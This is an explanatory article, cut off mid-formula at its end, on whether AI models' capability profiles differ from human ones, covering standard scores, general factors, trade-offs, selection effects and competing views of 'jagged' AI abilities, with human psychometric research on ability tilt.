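# Whether AI systems combine skills differently from people

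## What a capability profile is and how two can differ

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer code, answer medical questions, translate and argue. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how abilities like these are related in people. Researchers are now studying whether an AI model that is very good at one thing tends to be good at another, and whether its strengths and weaknesses combine as a person's do.

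In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a proof by an internal research model of its Claude family that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved rule for moving the points of a space with infinitely many directions) must map some smaller closed part of that space into itself, trivial cases aside. The model built an operator that does not, and *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) records that three independent proof checkers passed the formal version. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The AI models shifted people's agreement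 4.6 percentage points further than a group of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Two other Claude models took part in the persuasion research, but the one that built the counterexample did not, so no single Claude model has yet been shown to do both.

The pairing of mathematical and debating skill looks odd in people. Research mathematicians and champion debaters are usually different people, with different training and, by popular stereotype, different temperaments. The debaters in the study had competed for almost nine years on average, years that a mathematician spends on mathematics. Judging how odd the pairing is requires comparing the abilities on a common scale.

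### Profiles and the human yardstick

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability profile is the set of a system's or a person's scores across many abilities. Two profiles can differ in overall level, as when one model beats another by the same margin on every ability. They can also differ in shape, as when one model is better at mathematics and the other at writing, but their average scores are equal.

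Raw scores make a poor profile, because 70 per cent on a hard exam and 70 per cent on an easy one mean different things. The usual remedy is a human norm, the average and spread of a stated group of people on the same test. If $x$ is a model's score, $\mu$ the human average and $\sigma$ the human standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores scatter), then the standard score is

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

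the number of standard deviations by which the model lies above or below the human average. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, work this out for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mathematics competition for strong school students. The model solved 13.20 problems on average, the human contestants 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a standard score of 1.99. If the scores follow a bell curve, that puts the model in about the top 3 per cent of contestants.

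The standard score depends heavily on who those people are. Compared with ordinary adults, the same 13.20 would give a far higher standard score. Morris and colleagues allow either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts as the norm, and their illustration uses both, comparing mathematics with expert contestants and visual puzzles with a human average. When a profile mixes norms like this, some of its bumps come from the choice of people and would disappear with a different choice.

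Some profiles include no human norm. The method in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) places each AI agent relative to the other agents in its catalogue, with no absolute zero. This allows the level and shape of two agents' profiles to be compared, but it cannot show that every agent in the catalogue is weak at the same thing by human standards. To address this, the paper suggests estimating agents and human participants together on one scale.

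### Correlation and the general factor

Correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across a group. It ranges from −1, where one score falls in exact proportion as the other rises, through 0, where the scores have no straight-line relationship, to 1, where they rise together in exact proportion. In people, scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Ilić and Gignac apply the same method to AI by treating benchmarks as the tests and models as the test-takers.

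Even with a correlation of that size, few people excel at both abilities. If skill in mathematics and skill in persuasion were unrelated, one person in 10,000 would be in the top 1 per cent for both. If they correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be roughly one in 800. The rarity of such people is therefore not enough to show that the two abilities conflict.

When a whole set of tests correlates positively, a general factor may summarise it: the single statistical dimension that captures most of what the tests have in common. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between all pairs of tests and looks for one hidden quantity that would reproduce them. It then gives each test a loading, which expresses how strongly the test reflects that quantity. In symbols, with all scores standardised, person or model $i$ scores

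$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

on test $j$, where $g_i$ is the general factor, $\lambda_j$ the loading and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ whatever is peculiar to that test. Two tests with loadings of 0.7 should then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which is about the human figure. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets this single-factor picture beside its opposite, in which every benchmark measures a separate ability and all correlations between benchmarks are zero. The paper calls the picture of separate abilities the naive assumption behind many leaderboards.

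A general factor describes how a population varies, so finding one requires testing many people or many models. Even when the factor is strong, an individual person or model can have an uneven profile.

### How a language model acquires its abilities

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. This gives the network a broad base of information that nobody has yet shaped for a purpose.

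Post-training shapes a model's capability profile. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, and reward it for answers that human raters prefer and for correct results on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. A program can check much of mathematics, but not whether a conversation changed somebody's mind, at least not without asking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of the progress since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, and less of it to larger models alone.

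### Two senses of "uneven"

Abilities can be uneven across a population of models or within a single model. They are uneven across a population if the correlations between them are low or negative, so that the models that lead in mathematics may trail in writing. A single model's profile is uneven if its standard scores, calculated relative to human performance, lie far apart.

The table illustrates how much these can differ, using invented standard scores for four models on three tests, relative to a human norm.

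| Model | Mathematics | Writing | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.0 | −2.1 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 |

The models rank in the same order on every test, and their scores rise in regular steps, so each pair of tests correlates at exactly 1. A factor analysis would find one general factor that accounts for all the differences between models. Yet each model's profile is very uneven. Every model scores at least two standard deviations below the human average on visual puzzles, lower than about 98 people in 100, while Model D scores higher than about 98 people in 100 in mathematics. The gap between a model's best and worst test also grows with its overall ability, from 2.8 standard deviations for Model A to 4.0 for Model D.

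This happens because correlation ignores averages. One could subtract another five points from every model's score on visual puzzles and no correlation would change.

In people, the two kinds of unevenness are linked, which may be why we don't usually distinguish them in everyday speech. Standard scores are defined so that the human average on every test is zero. If two tests correlate at $r$, the average squared gap between a person's two scores is $2(1-r)$. At a correlation of 1, there is no gap, and everyone has a flat profile. At 0.5, the typical gap is one standard deviation, so few people have a flat profile even though the group average is flat.

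For AI models on the human yardstick, the average score need not be zero and can differ from test to test. Write $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the models' average standard scores on two tests, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for how widely the models scatter on each. The average squared gap is then

$$(m_1-m_2)^2 + s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2rs_1s_2 .$$

Only the last term contains the correlation. For mathematics and visual puzzles in the table, the whole expression equals 11.76, of which 11.56 comes from the difference in averages.

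The reverse is also possible. Four models could all score within a tenth of a standard deviation of the human average on every test, with their ranking changing from test to test. The correlations between tests may then be zero or negative, even though each model's profile is almost flat.

Morris and colleagues reserve the word "jaggedness" for unevenness in an AI system's profile relative to a human norm, and measure it with a single number, the jaggedness index. Other writers use the word more loosely. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) applies it to several patterns, including larger models doing worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks and accuracy falling when a model spends more steps on reasoning. Neither pattern involves a comparison with people, so a model could show both and still have a profile much like a person's.

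### Three things called a trade-off

In a trade-off, gaining one ability causes a loss, or a smaller gain, in another. This is a stronger claim than saying that two abilities are unrelated, since gaining one of two unrelated abilities doesn't limit the other. A negative correlation alone can't establish a trade-off, because it doesn't show what caused it. *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters*, a study of water fleas, cites oaks whose growth and reproduction were negatively correlated. Climate was affecting both, though the trees appeared to be dividing a fixed supply of resources between them. The paper recommends identifying the constraint before calling something a trade-off.

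One possible constraint is capacity, where one skill takes up room that another needs. In a language model, that room is the network's fixed number of weights. Once the system reaches this limit, more practice does not help, but a larger network would. A system with room to spare does not have this conflict, however many skills it already has.

Time is a separate constraint from capacity. A student who spends an evening on mathematics can't spend it on debating, even if her brain has room for both skills. A model's training is similarly divided among skills. Longer training would remove this conflict without enlarging the network, so researchers can use it to tell a shortage of time from a shortage of capacity.

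Real constraints of either sort can be invisible across a population. Suppose that skill grows with hours of study. One student spends 30 hours on mathematics and 10 on debating, another does the opposite, and a third spends 40 on each. The third student is better than the others at both subjects, and the correlation between the subjects across the three students is slightly positive, at 0.14, although each student gives up an hour of one subject for every hour of the other. Biologists call this the Y-model, after work by van Noordwijk and de Jong. As *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* explains, the model predicts a visible trade-off only when individuals differ more in how they divide their resources than in how much they have. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* suggests that this may be why reviews of animal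 studies so often find little evidence of the trade-offs that theory predicts.

The warning applies fairly strongly to AI, because models differ enormously in the resources used to build them. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample had from about 100 million to more than 80 billion weights and other adjustable values. Differences this large in total resources could easily hide a trade-off in how they are divided.

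Selection produces the opposite error, an apparent trade-off where no constraint exists. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 are excellent mathematicians and 100 are excellent persuaders. The two talents are unrelated, so 10 people have both. If the public hears only of people with at least one of these talents, it hears of 190. Only 10 of the 100 famous mathematicians are also excellent persuaders, but all 90 of the other famous people are, since persuasion is what made them famous. To someone who knows only of these 190 people, excelling at mathematics seems to make people less persuasive. This selection effect may explain some of the surprise at a machine that can both prove theorems and persuade.

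Research samples pass through such filters too. Güllich and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that, among adults at the highest levels of performance, peak performance correlates negatively with early performance. The researcher Michel Nivard replied that the two correlate positively in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the sign (reproduced in *Selektions bias*, a 2025 post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne). His argument shows that selection is enough to produce the pattern, but it doesn't rule out other causes. There is a similar dispute about intelligence and conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and persistent. *Intelligence, Personality and Tolerance of Ambiguity* reviews evidence that their negative correlation may come from selected samples and that the true correlation may be zero or positive. It also cites newer results from employees that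 partly support the idea that one trait really does compensate for the other. A sample of AI models would have the same defect if it included only models at the top of a leaderboard.

Statistical processing can also make skills appear to trade off, even without selection. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) removes the general component from models' benchmark scores and finds that four of six pairs of benchmarks then correlate negatively in two successive periods. It concludes that knowledge trades off against code, and school arithmetic against competition mathematics. But removing what tests share pushes the correlations between the remainders downward, even if the skills don't conflict. If four tests correlate equally and positively, removing their main common component leaves every pair correlated at exactly −1/3. This procedure should therefore produce negative correlations, and training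 a model on one skill and measuring what happens to the other would give better evidence of a trade-off.

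## Four views of how an AI system's skills fit together

Researchers studying the same AI models disagree about what the models' skill profiles mean, largely because they have different ideas about where skills come from. Some think language models have their own pattern of strengths, which has little in common with a person's. Others think a single underlying capability improves every skill at once. A more commercial explanation is that models look broadly able because developers pay for one skill after another. Some writers doubt that there is a puzzle at all, because a test of human faculties will make any other kind of mind look odd.

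On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a prediction that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it became "superhuman at general intelligence". Each of the four views needs to explain this forecast. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Lee (2023) reported it as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, but it is also a claim that one skill will develop ahead of the rest.

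Part of that claim is true almost by definition. If general superintelligence means beating people at everything that matters, it cannot arrive before superhuman persuasion, and the two would arrive together only if persuasion were the last skill to get there. The substantive part is that persuasion will come "well before" general superintelligence. So far the forecast has held up. In June 2026, *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) reported experiments in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than human experts did. Two months later, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that AI did not yet amount to a data centre full of geniuses. No one knows how long the gap will last.

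### A pattern of its own

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI systems. Someone who can do university calculus can almost certainly split a restaurant bill, but an AI system may beat most people at advanced mathematics and then fail a primary-school problem. It may answer a question perfectly, then answer poorly when someone rewords it in a way that makes no difference to a human reader. It may also summarise one book accurately and then, just as confidently, summarise another that doesn't exist.

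One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total. Every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with details like this.

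Mitchell's explanation is that people and language models learn in entirely different ways. People have bodies and curiosity, and they learn by acting on the world and seeing what happens, while a language model learns from text and from the preferences of human raters. The model's resulting picture of the world may not have the same structure as ours, so there is no reason to expect the skills that depend on it to cluster as ours do. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

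The kiwi problem is now weak evidence, because the Apple researchers tested models from 2025 or earlier and AI has since settled research problems in mathematics. But Mitchell's argument doesn't depend on any one failure. It requires new models to keep failing at some tasks where a person with the same strengths would succeed.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also expect the unevenness to last, and treat it as a structural property of today's networks and training methods. They cite work from 2013 that found blind spots in neural networks that nobody would have predicted from the networks' strengths. They also cite reports that some abilities appear in large models with no sign of them in smaller ones, though they note that other researchers attribute this to the scoring method. They describe a model as having a floor of general ability with spikes rising above it, and say a higher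 floor makes new spikes more likely. This leaves some room for a general capability. They acknowledge that the unevenness could be temporary if a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and repair its weak points.

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, has reasons that depend less on the inside of the network and more on the tasks. The transcript of her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, lists four:

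- Developers can reward a model automatically for working code, but not for a good business strategy, whose results take years to appear.
- A codebase is text that anyone can paste into a model. The knowledge of a university grants manager is not: it includes which guidance is out of date and which colleague will approve an exception.
- Some settings are hostile. A scientist's AI assistant has nobody trying to trick it, but a military system does.
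- Physical work lags behind mental work, and many jobs that look purely mental turn out to need some of both. An event planner can do most of the job online but still benefits from walking round the venue.

Toner grants that AI may eventually beat people at most or all things, but she objects to skipping to that end point. She trained as a chemical engineer, and compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates. The temperature will eventually even out, but for a long time the fluid is full of hot and cold swirls, and people living through the transition are in the swirls. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study that named AI's "jagged frontier", makes a similar point in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. He writes that better models change the shape of the frontier without smoothing it. Since a system works only as well as its worst component, even a small weakness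 can stop it from taking over a whole job.

If these writers are right, a model's mathematical ability is a poor guide to how persuasive it will be. Combinations of skills that are rare in people should be unsurprising in AI, and AI systems should often have one skill but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that is very persuasive but bad at getting facts right. Persuasion itself may involve separate skills that AI acquires at different times. Toner thinks that AI could already build a relationship with one person by text in 2025 or earlier, but expects it to take a long time to match an experienced executive on a video call full of people with different interests and hang-ups.

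Altman's forecast fits this view, with persuasion as a skill in which AI systems excel early, but the opposite forecast would have fitted just as well. Toner at least explains which tasks should lag and why. Mitchell argues only that the pattern will differ from the human one, a claim that is hard to refute and not much use for predicting what comes next.

### One capability that lifts everything

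Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI offered two explanations, which he called "deep" and "contingent". Under the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything.

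Burnham describes this world without committing to it. The nearest thing to a prominent defender is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who explained his reasoning in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Since 2017, Amodei has held what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which says that clever techniques matter little and that progress depends on a few ingredients, none of them specific to a skill: computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and some engineering to keep the calculation numerically stable.

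Amodei argues that skills carry over to new tasks mainly when the training data is broad. OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on a narrow set of literary texts, and Amodei recalls that progress on those texts did not carry over well to other kinds. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on a wide range of internet text, and skills began to carry over. He remembers giving the model a list of houses with their sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. It was doing a rough linear regression, fitting a line through the numbers, on an example it had never seen.

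Amodei thinks the same thing is now happening in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Developers began with competition mathematics, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. Patel objected that companies build special practice environments to teach models to use Slack or a web browser, which a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need. Amodei answered that, at Anthropic at least, "the goal is not to teach the model every possible skill". He said developers want enough variety for the model to generalise, as it did in pre-training, and that training on checkable tasks already substantially improves performance on tasks that nobody can check automatically.

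The last claim matters most, and it is the hardest for an outsider to assess, since Amodei runs a company that sells these models and was speaking partly from what he sees there. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, finds him mostly right but adds that models do less well outside the tasks they trained on. Epoch AI has some independent evidence against the idea that models can do only what they have practised. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, and they program nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But both results involve puzzles or code, so they are weak evidence about a skill as different as persuasion.

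Amodei defends a weaker view than Burnham's deep world. He calls the frontier of AI ability "a little bit uneven" and has some doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He believes that skills from broad training generalize widely, but this doesn't require a single quantity to underlie them all.

One candidate for this quantity is the length over which a system can keep its reasoning coherent. Epoch AI suggests that gains in its general index may come largely from this. If so, a long proof and a long argument with a sceptic would depend on the same ability. On the deep view, then, the models that are best at mathematics should also be the most persuasive, and improving either skill should improve the other.

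It might seem to follow that Altman was wrong, because no skill can run far ahead if all of them rise together. That doesn't follow. Suppose that model $i$ has a single capability $g_i$, and that its standard score on skill $j$, relative to human experts, is

$$z_{ij} = a_j + \lambda_j g_i ,$$

where $a_j$ is the skill's starting point and $\lambda_j$, a positive number, is how strongly the skill responds to the capability. The model overtakes the average expert once $g_i$ exceeds $-a_j/\lambda_j$. Let both skills respond equally, with $\lambda = 1$, and let persuasion start at −1 and mathematics at −3. Then AI passes human persuaders when $g$ reaches 1 and mathematicians only when it reaches 3. If $g$ grows slowly, years could separate the two events, although one number explains everything.

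So the deep view is compatible with AI overtaking people at different skills in almost any order. The view rules out a large gain in one skill with no gain in another, and the order doesn't show whether such a gain has occurred.

### Skills bought one at a time

In Burnham's contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each one. As a result, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game go, fits this view. It was superhuman at go but could not be used for anything else.

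Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. Once he had allowed for general capability, Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at working independently with software and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which seemed to match where the company had put its effort. That evidence looks different now that an unreleased Claude model has found the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. Perhaps Anthropic started putting effort into mathematics, or the model's general capability rose enough to improve its mathematics too. The proof is equally good evidence for both explanations, so one can learn little about causes from a model's successes.

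Burnham puts more weight on developers' spending. They invest heavily in specialised data and practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if skills spread freely. But Amodei's answer to Patel also applies here, since a developer might buy a thousand specialised environments for their variety. Burnham suggests that a cleaner test would be to find a benchmark of something unusual, make sure that no model has seen its questions, and check whether scores on it still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

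Even if developers can train AI systems in any skill given enough resources, some skills may take far more than others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who are sceptical of forecasts of explosive AI progress, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their premise is that AI improves fastest where a computer can mark the result, and that this progress need not carry over to work where success is hard to recognise. They do not claim that abilities are wholly separate, as the contingent world requires. In a related essay, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that whatever is precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise. If that is right, benchmarks lean towards the skills that are easiest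 to train.

They base the chasm partly on their experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them early based on poor or synthetic data. They did not change course when it would have helped, and they stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. That sounds like a lack of judgement, which is hard to reward automatically. But some of the failures fit this explanation less well. For example, the agents also broke a strict limit on the length of their papers, which a computer can easily check.

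The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team acknowledges that its well-known position in the debate could have influenced the work. It brought in collaborators who disagreed with it, and they continued to disagree about the cause. Some thought that the agents lacked creativity, and others thought that the agents had become fixed on an early idea.

Amodei sees skills spreading from checkable to uncheckable tasks, while Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between the two. Both can be true. If a year of training adds 10 points on checkable tasks and 4 on uncheckable ones, skills have spread and the gap has grown by 6 points. The two camps disagree about how large the gain on uncheckable tasks is, and whether it is large enough for AI systems to reach a human level on them before long.

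Persuasion is hard to place in this view because it is neither clearly checkable nor clearly open-ended. People can score how persuasive an argument is, but each score takes a willing person several minutes, while a computer can test code in seconds. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument. Its writer guesses that superhuman mathematics and programming will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, unless AI has begun to improve itself explosively by then. The writer immediately partly retracts this guess, because language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court.

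The doubt was justified, because mathematics did not have the long lead that the writer guessed, even if one can argue about which results count as "superhuman". AI had outdone elite debaters by June 2026, and the invariant subspace proof came in December. AI had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but some teenagers also won gold that year.

On the contingent view, technical skill and persuasion appear together if developers work on both, so Altman's forecast was about what companies would choose to build. A company that doesn't want a highly persuasive model can therefore decline to train one. On the deep view, a single capability improves every skill, so the company gets persuasion along with mathematics and has to restrain it afterwards.

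### A human yardstick

The remaining view, which Majumdar (2026) argues for in *The Relativity of AGI*, is that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow set of natural and cultural tasks. We think of human intelligence as general because it copes with nearly everything we ask of it, but we mostly ask it to do what people can do. People fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine. They easily follow hints and implied meanings in conversation, but only because they grew up surrounded by them.

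Majumdar turns this into a definition. Let $A$ be a system, $B$ its budget of time and computing, and $\mu$ a mix of tasks, which states how likely each task is to come up. If $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ is the system's score on task $\tau$, its generality is the average score over tasks from that mix:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right].$$

The mix of tasks is part of the definition of generality, so nobody can say how general a system is without specifying the mix. In an invented example, an AI system scores 0.9 on proofs and 0.3 on practical errands, while a person scores 0.5 and 0.8. If four tasks in five are proofs, the system averages 0.78 and the person 0.56. If four in five are errands, the system averages 0.42 and the person 0.74. The system is more general under the first mix and the person under the second, even though their skills are the same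 in both.

Measuring jaggedness against a human norm favours people, because it subtracts the strengths and weaknesses they have in common. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, calling jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". The norm could equally be a large group of language models. Most adults would then be very jagged, far below average at recalling statutes or reading thirty languages and far above average at folding a shirt.

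The tests themselves add distortions. Although Mitchell thinks that AI really does have an alien pattern of skills, she points out in The Yale Review that tests for people carry unstated assumptions, for instance that the person taking them hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. A bar exam is informative about a human candidate because nobody can pass it by recalling a library. The same mark from a language model may mean something else. A contest between an AI and a human debater has a similar flaw, because debating well depends partly on recalling the right fact in time.

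Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that every measure of AI capability distorts the size of differences in ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, and a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. An uneven profile compares distances on different tests, so it contains all of these distortions.

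This objection is limited, because rescaling a test doesn't change who beat whom. If a model outscores 98 people in 100 on one test and 2 in 100 on another, no choice of units will close that gap. Only a different choice of tests or people could, and sometimes we have good reason to keep the ones we have. For example, an employer who uses an AI for a job that people designed needs the skills people bring to it, so the mismatch matters to that employer even though it is relative to human beings.

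On this view, there may be nothing to explain about a system being good at both mathematics and persuasion except why we expected otherwise, since it learns both from the same body of text and doesn't have to divide a career between them. How persuasive it looks also depends on what counts as persuasion. By October 2025, Altman was worried about a different kind. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he said that a model talking with the whole world might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Both could be right, because a tiny push on each person adds up when everybody talks to the same system. Tests against a human debater wouldn't detect this effect, because no debater talks to everybody.

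By this reasoning, only half of Altman's 2023 forecast can be tested. "Superhuman persuasion" can be defined by naming the opponents and the kind of conversation. But the meaning of "superhuman at general intelligence" depends on a list of tasks, and people who choose different lists could disagree for years about whether it has happened.

### What each view leads one to expect

The defenders of these views have not addressed every question, so several entries in the table are inferences from their premises. The deep column describes Burnham's strict version, in which one capability lies behind everything, a stronger claim than Amodei makes.

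| Question | Own pattern | One capability (deep) | Bought singly (contingent) | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do human abilities trade off? | No, similar skills come together | No prediction | No prediction | Perhaps, since people specialise |
| Do abilities rise together across AI models? | Loosely | Strongly, even on skills nobody trained for | Yes, where developers pay for all of them | Depends on the choice of benchmarks |
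| How uneven is one model beside a person? | Very, and in unexpected places | Uneven if skills start from different levels | Weak where spending is low or checking is hard | Very, but people would look uneven by an AI norm |
| Do technical skill and persuasion go together in AI? | One says little about the other | Yes, the same models lead in both | Only if developers work on both | Depends on the test of persuasion |
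| Does training one skill cost another? | Side effects are hard to predict | No, it lifts the other | Only by using up the budget | No prediction |
| Will the unevenness shrink? | Not soon | Gaps may remain while every skill passes human level | Where developers spend and can check results | Depends on the tests and the people in the norm |

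## Whether human abilities trade off against each other

In mental tests, human abilities mostly don't trade off against each other. People with above-average verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills and memories, contrary to the stereotype of the brilliant engineer who cannot win an argument.

As the first section noted, scores on such tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Ilić and Gignac add, from earlier research, that the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. These are nearly the same finding, because if every test correlates equally with the general factor, the factor's share of the variance equals the correlation between any two tests.

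The figures vary with the tests. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which draws on a large British health study, four tests correlate at 0.30 to 0.41 and the general factor accounts for 40 per cent of the variance. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, points out that real sets of test results often contain some correlations that are low, zero or negative. It suggests that these may come from faulty items, which designers should remove from later versions. That may be good advice, but following it will make the remaining correlations look more uniformly positive.

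Even so, people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be better than average at others. This rules out the strong form of the stereotype, but a weaker form could still be true. As with the students who divided their hours between mathematics and debating, a real trade-off can stay hidden when people differ more in their total resources than in how they divide them.

### Why scores rise together

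Charles Spearman, the psychologist who first described the pattern, attributed it to a common cause. According to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, he thought of the general factor as mental energy, and a later researcher proposed mental speed. Either would help with every task, so we would not expect a person with more of it to be worse at any of them. Most researchers accept that a general factor can describe the correlations, but they still disagree about what that factor is.

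A second account, sampling theory, does not assume a common cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that, on this theory, any two tests share some basic mental processes, and this overlap makes their scores correlate. Suppose two tasks each depend equally on ten processes, three of which they share, and that strength in one process is unrelated to strength in another. Scores on the two tasks will then correlate at 0.3. If each test could measure a single process, the correlations would disappear. On this account, abilities in mathematics and persuasion should correlate to the extent that they use the same processes, such as keeping track of a long chain of reasoning.

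The theory of mutualism comes closest to the opposite of a trade-off. It holds that abilities begin unrelated and then help each other grow. A child who reads well gets more out of a mathematics textbook, for example, and a child who reasons well can follow harder books. Correlations between abilities should therefore strengthen as children develop.

The evidence on this prediction is mixed. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that correlations between tests do increase with age. But *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) found no consistent trend among 17,979 American children tested up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and fifth grade. The general factor's loading fell from 0.88 to 0.84 on mathematics and from 0.72 to 0.60 on a working-memory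 test, but rose from 0.81 to 0.83 on reading.

A general factor is weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms, because each of them would produce one. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* notes that researchers have also found dominant general factors in personality, job satisfaction, leadership and physical ability. Mental energy seems unlikely to explain all of those. General factors in AI models are likewise weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

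### Tilt and the division of time

If developing one skill does hold back another, the most obvious reason is that people have limited time to practise. Research on this idea uses tilt, the difference between a person's scores on two abilities. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* (Kato and Scherbaum, 2023) illustrates tilt with the SAT, an American college admission test. One student scores 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal skills, and another scores 500 and 300. Both have a tilt of 200 towards mathematics, although the first scores 300 points higher in each subject.

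Thomas Coyle's *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (2018) reviews research on tilt, including his own. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave the SAT to children in the top 1 per cent of ability at about age 12 and followed them into adulthood. Their total scores predicted their level of achievement, including income and education, and their tilt predicted the field they achieved it in. Those who leaned towards mathematics tended to earn science and engineering degrees and patents, while those who leaned towards verbal skills tended to earn humanities degrees and publish books. Coyle and his colleagues found a similar pattern in a representative survey of young Americans.

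They also found an apparent trade-off, in that students with a mathematical tilt did better on other mathematics tests, but worse on other verbal tests once the researchers had removed the general factor. The effects averaged about 0.28 in size. Coyle favours investment theory, the idea that students have limited time, so those who invest it in mathematics get better at mathematics and fall behind in the skills they neglect.

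Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *Still spurious*, object that tilt would produce such results even if nobody had invested anything. If $X$ and $Y$ are standardised scores in mathematics and verbal skills, and $Z$ is any third measure, then the correlation between tilt and $Z$ is

$$r_{(X-Y)Z} = \frac{r_{XZ}-r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{2(1-r_{XY})}} .$$

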